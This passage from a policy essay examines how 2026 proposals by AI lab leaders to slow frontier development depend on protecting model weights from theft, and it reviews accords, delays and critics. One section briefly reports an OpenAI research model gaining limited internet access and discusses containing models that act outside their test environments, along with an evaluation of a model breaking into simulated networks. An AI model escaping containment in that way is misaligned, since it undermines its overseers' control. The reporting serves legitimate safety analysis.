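Altman endorsed the September essay within hours, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

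This was a bigger change than Amodei's, since in May 2025 Altman was still asking the Senate for regulation "that does not slow us down". Delaying a share sale is also more expensive than writing an op-ed, although Mok warns that such statements also have competitive and financial motives.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text.

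The proposal needs good security to work, because a limit restrains only the companies that accept it. A thief who copied a model just below the limit could continue training it. If "adequate safeguards" included protecting the weights from theft by states, the proposal would make security a condition of progress, which Altman's 2024 op-ed did not do.

### Why a slowdown needs better security

In 2025 Amodei could reply to the critics that stolen weights soon go out of date. That reply gets weaker as American companies slow down, because a stolen model then stays close to the best models for longer.

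Waiting periods could also give a thief a head start. In November Amodei proposed that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A thief who copied the model on the first day could use it for AI research immediately, while its developer waited.

A theft that nobody notices would do the most harm, because a country that wants to slow down by no more than its lead has to know how large the lead is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US is nine months ahead and slows to two-thirds of China's pace for 18 months, which uses up six months of the lead. The table compares this plan with one in which the US keeps pace with China, and shows where each ends if China steals the best American model after six months without anyone noticing.

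| US policy over 18 months | No theft | Unnoticed theft after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps pace with China | 9 months ahead | Level |
| Slows to two-thirds of China's pace | 3 months ahead | 4 months behind |

The theft itself sets the US back fewer months if it slows down, seven instead of nine, because it has already used up part of its lead. But the US ends up behind China, which Amodei calls a grave danger, while trying to follow his rule. If the Americans discovered the theft immediately, they could return to full speed and stay level with China. RAND warns that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, so the Americans might not discover it that quickly.

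The example assumes that China has enough chips to build on what it stole and that its own pace doesn't depend on America's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes the second assumption, arguing that a US slowdown would also slow China because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. If much of China's progress depends on American models, slowing down would use up less of the US lead than the table shows. Any model China stole would also be weaker. That is a good argument for a slowdown, but it doesn't help the US much if China steals the best American model.

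An agreement with China would leave the same gap. Inspectors might be able to check that Chinese laboratories weren't training models beyond an agreed limit. But a country could obey the limit and still get such a model by stealing it, which would leave no training run for inspectors to find.

### What the essays and the accord require

Amodei made his clearest demand in the June essay, where he wrote that developers of advanced models "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights". He added that they should regularly have people try to break through their defences, and work with the government against "major threat actors". Neither company had requested this kind of binding rule in March 2025.

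He didn't define "strong", and it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed. Under his plan the government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Theft is not one of them, although a regulator might argue that a dangerous model with poor protection is a hacking risk.

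He modelled these rules on aviation, but thought that the most powerful systems might later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The nuclear comparison may already fit the weights better, because much of the regulation of nuclear material is meant to prevent theft, while aviation regulators mainly check that planes are safe to fly.

His September plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
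2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

As he summarised them, none of the steps is specifically about theft, though common standards could cover it. He also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

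In November he went further and proposed that companies be required to assess their security risks, along with alignment and monitoring, each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government could block training and internal use, as well as release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In principle, a regulator could then stop a company from training a model it could not protect. This would fill much of the gap in the June proposal because it would apply before there was anything to steal. It would protect against China only if the assessment covered whether the company could keep out state attackers.

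Between the two essays, on 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic both attended the meeting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight and adds that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a blunter summary, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

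According to these accounts, the accord covers who checks a company but doesn't set which kinds of attackers the company must keep out. Auditors could examine how well a company guards its weights, but one that chose a standard designed for ordinary hackers could pass its audit and still lose its best model to a routine Chinese operation. The accord therefore doesn't close the gap between what Amodei asked for in June and what the law required.

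### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than the company then had. It had therefore postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei added that the company had not suffered a security incident and had no credible grounds to suspect one.

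This delay is the best evidence so far that either man would give up speed to protect the weights. It is also an admission that Anthropic's existing protection was not good enough for the model it was about to train. ASL-3, the last standard it had described in detail, did not cover attacks by states that target the company. Amodei didn't say when he announced the delay whether the new standard was meant to stop them.

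People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during it. Lifland himself thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs.

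The delay could be worthwhile whether it shortens the lead by three days or by the full six weeks. Suppose the lead is nine months and a single theft would erase it. Losing three days is then justified if the delay lowers the chance of theft by about one percentage point. Losing six weeks requires a reduction of about 15 points, which is demanding but possible if the old defences were weak. But if Anthropic could improve its security while losing only a few days of research, competition is a poor explanation for not having done it sooner.

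### OpenAI's containment and a break-in

OpenAI's best-known security changes that autumn dealt with a different danger, that of models gaining internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test this containment.

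A model that acts outside its test environment is a separate problem from theft of its weights. The model may attack other people's computers while its weights stay on the company's own, and a thief can copy the weights of an obedient model. The Hugging Face incident is therefore no evidence that China has OpenAI's weights. Some defences help with both problems. For example, cutting a training system off from the internet helps contain the model and closes one route for a thief to send out the weights. But containment won't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to handle the weights.

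OpenAI also seems to have had an ordinary break-in. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the cybersecurity startup Hacktron got into the company in July by taking over two employee accounts. The Tom's Hardware report he links to describes hackers who used Claude tools, reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to it to prove they had access.

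Access to code does not give access to weights, which OpenAI described in 2024 as having extra approval rules. But the code may contain algorithmic insights, and this was at least the second time outsiders had reached internal material of that kind, after the forum break-in of 2023. Harjas writes that startups have broken into AI laboratories within hours. If it took only hours here, the systems holding the code fell well short of SL3, which is meant to withstand attacks lasting months.

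AI is also making attacks cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, though with safeguards off, no active defenders and some extra starting access. That is within the $1,000 budget RAND allowed an amateur. Real companies have defenders, who can use the same models, so this doesn't mean an amateur could now steal from OpenAI. But RAND's budgets probably understate what each class of attacker can do, and a company that met RAND's SL3 measures in 2024 may need more to keep out the criminals those measures were meant to stop. A spy agency that stole a strong hacking model could also use it to steal later models.

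Both companies now give outside evaluators access. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like an employee's, and OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. Amodei described the evaluators' job as checking that companies keep their safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing alignment. This is different from hiring a team to test security by trying to steal the weights. The evaluators could still help with security if the companies made specific promises for them to check, such as which attackers their defences should stop and by what date.

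### Whether better security would encourage racing

Harjas argues that it makes no sense for America to let its laboratories push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. This argument supports a slowdown only until the weights are secure, which is awkward for people who want one for other reasons. Once rivals can no longer steal what the winner builds, there is more to gain from winning.

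A rough calculation supports this worry. Suppose extra effort would put the US three months further ahead, but there is a 50% chance that China steals the result and cancels the gain. The expected gain is then 1.5 months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected gain rises to 2.7 months, almost twice as much.

The companies' behaviour suggests that the effect is smaller in practice. In 2024 and 2025 they raced even though RAND's researchers and some of their own former staff thought their defences were poor, so the risk of theft evidently did not hold them back much. They were also racing one another. By Amodei's account, American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, and better protection against Beijing hardly changes what Anthropic gains by beating OpenAI.

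Good security also makes racing harder, because it takes time and slows research. Anthropic's higher standard delayed a training run, and the isolated networks in the draft SL5 standard would delay much more. Weak security keeps the race close, because each theft could let China catch up, and by Amodei's argument neither country would then dare to slow down. A country with a well-guarded lead of nine months can use it to proceed more cautiously or try to extend it. It might well choose to race, so a slowdown also needs rules such as waiting periods.

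China's reaction is more worrying. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Theft is probably the least violent way for China to catch up quickly, so preventing it could make sabotage or war more tempting. But any lasting American lead would carry this danger, including one based on chip controls. Leaving the weights exposed would be a poor way to reassure Beijing, since China would get the model without promising anything about safety. If Washington decided that sharing was safer than leading, it could negotiate the terms on which it shared.

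### Critics in China and the West

China's state-backed Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. It argued that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, and that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of the technology. A state newspaper could be expected to say this, but part of the charge is fair, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while Washington denies it chips. Rival countries can do both, and he welcomed a new hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents. But Beijing has less reason to slow down when the Americans proposing a slowdown openly want to keep China behind.

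Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that went viral in September. He reasoned that other companies' models would improve even if he worked less hard, so he had "no choice" but to join the arms race (Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Amodei reasoned similarly in January. Liu also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher can't speak for Chinese laboratories, but his post supports Amodei's view that they wouldn't slow down just because the Americans did.

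Western critics attack from opposite sides. One complaint is that slowing down would help China, as in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump likewise dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's rule of never slowing by more than the lead over China is a reasonable answer if the lead is real. If China could steal the best American model during the slowdown, Leavy's headline would be close to the truth.

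In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks that Anthropic is slowing down far too little, and says the inadequacy of the 14-day waiting period nearly leaves him speechless. Lifland is less critical. His group estimates that 14-day waits would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept them up while AI was speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, but he concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can also do this, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to gain influence that it could partly have from second place.

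Bauschard argues that the September essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety but assumes that it will obey the Chinese government when he discusses China. This criticism is not quite fair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first warns that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and then describes what China could do if it avoided that. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what a lead consists of. The US may be ahead in the best models while China is ahead in putting AI into factories and vehicles. Stolen weights would close the gap in models and leave China's other advantages in place, so the US could end up behind China after a theft.

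Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the criticism that bears most directly on sincerity. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions first. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay it. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would force its competitors to adopt practices it already has. That was a reasonable suspicion in September, and the evaluators are a good example. It fits the proposals on weight security less well. Two months later Amodei admitted that Anthropic did not yet have the security it wanted for its next model, so a law requiring that level of protection would have held up Anthropic too.
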